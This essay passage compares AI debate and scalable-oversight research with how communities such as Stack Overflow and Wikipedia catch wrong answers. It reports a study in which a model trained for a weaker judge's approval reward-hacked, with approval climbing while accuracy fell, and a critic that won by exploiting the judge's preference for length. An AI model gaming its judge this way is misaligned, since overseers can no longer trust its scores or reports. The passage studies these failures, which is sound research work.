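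Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Stack Overflow's votes also combine many judgements, but those judgements are less independent because each voter can see the current score.

Rival answers on Stack Overflow can expose mistakes, as a debate can, and some of the Purdue participants used the human answer to find mistakes in ChatGPT's. But a rival answer often solves the problem in another way without explaining what is wrong with the first. A comment can explain the mistake, but nobody has to write one, and newcomers can't. In the experiments, an equally capable opponent argued against every wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues found that a single independent critique gave the judge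 most of the benefit of a debate, and that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If the same is true of people, a site would gain more from one careful comment on each doubtful answer than from long arguments under a few.

Debate's supporters mainly want to use it in training, and the best evidence that it helps there came in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, the judge, approved its answers. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more answers while true accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Wen and colleagues had reported the same pattern with human raters. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct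 answers reached 77.3%.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which can also cut short a good explanation. A detailed comment on Stack Overflow can similarly impress readers whether or not it is right.

### Where the comparison with communities fails

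Communities can reject answers without judging them, as Stack Overflow does with machine-written ones. An AI developer can't reject everything its model writes, because it is training the model in order to use the answers. But it can do things moderators can't, such as ask the model the same question many times, assign it an opponent or retrain it.

Members of a community also choose what to check, whereas the experimenters gave questions to people who usually lacked the knowledge to answer them. A programmer who reads only questions about one library may notice a made-up setting at once. Laboratory results therefore probably exaggerate how often the community member who knows the topic best would miss an error. But they don't cover answers that no such member reads, and a large site may have many of those.

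The largest difference is what happens after a mistake. A person whose answer a moderator deletes gets one verdict, often without a reason. Some people adapt, for instance by removing the stock phrases that Wikipedia lists, but this mostly hides who wrote the text. Training adjusts a model after many verdicts and can strengthen any behavior that raises its score, including behavior no rater has noticed. An error that a moderator misses misleads the people who read that page, but if raters keep missing the same kind of error, the model may repeat it to everyone who uses it.

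The two are partly connected. OpenAI has a deal to train models on Stack Overflow's content, so a later model could learn wrong answers that members fail to catch. If a developer used the votes as ratings in training, voters' mistakes would affect the model too.

### Whether the tasks are too artificial

Unlike the questions in these experiments, real questions rarely come with two answers, one of which is certain to be right. People who need to know what a document says can usually open it, and they don't have to decide within three minutes. McAleese and colleagues called the story-reading debates a "toy setting", though they thought them invaluable for early research. Bowman and colleagues list similar limits in their own work. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had more information than the judge but not necessarily more ability. Models trained to be honest may also argue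 for false answers less skilfully than a deceptive model would.

The main defense of using answers with known errors is that researchers can't otherwise count the errors people miss. The tasks can also be realistic. CriticGPT's programming questions came from real requests to ChatGPT, and only some of the bugs were planted.

A method that fails in an easy laboratory task may still work elsewhere, because faults in an experiment, like those in Wen and colleagues' reading task, can produce a bad result by accident. It is safer to ask why a method worked or failed, and whether the same conditions hold elsewhere. Debate helped most when judges could trust the quotations. A Wikipedia editor can look up a quotation, so competing claims about a source should help that editor more than competing personal stories help a reader of r/changemyview.

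Communities could also run more realistic experiments themselves. Stack Exchange's volunteers built an imitation site to test whether people could recognise machine-written answers. A community could fill a similar site with answers already known to be right or wrong, and let members choose which ones to read and vote and comment as usual. It could then measure how many errors go undetected. An imitation site would also avoid misleading people who came for help.
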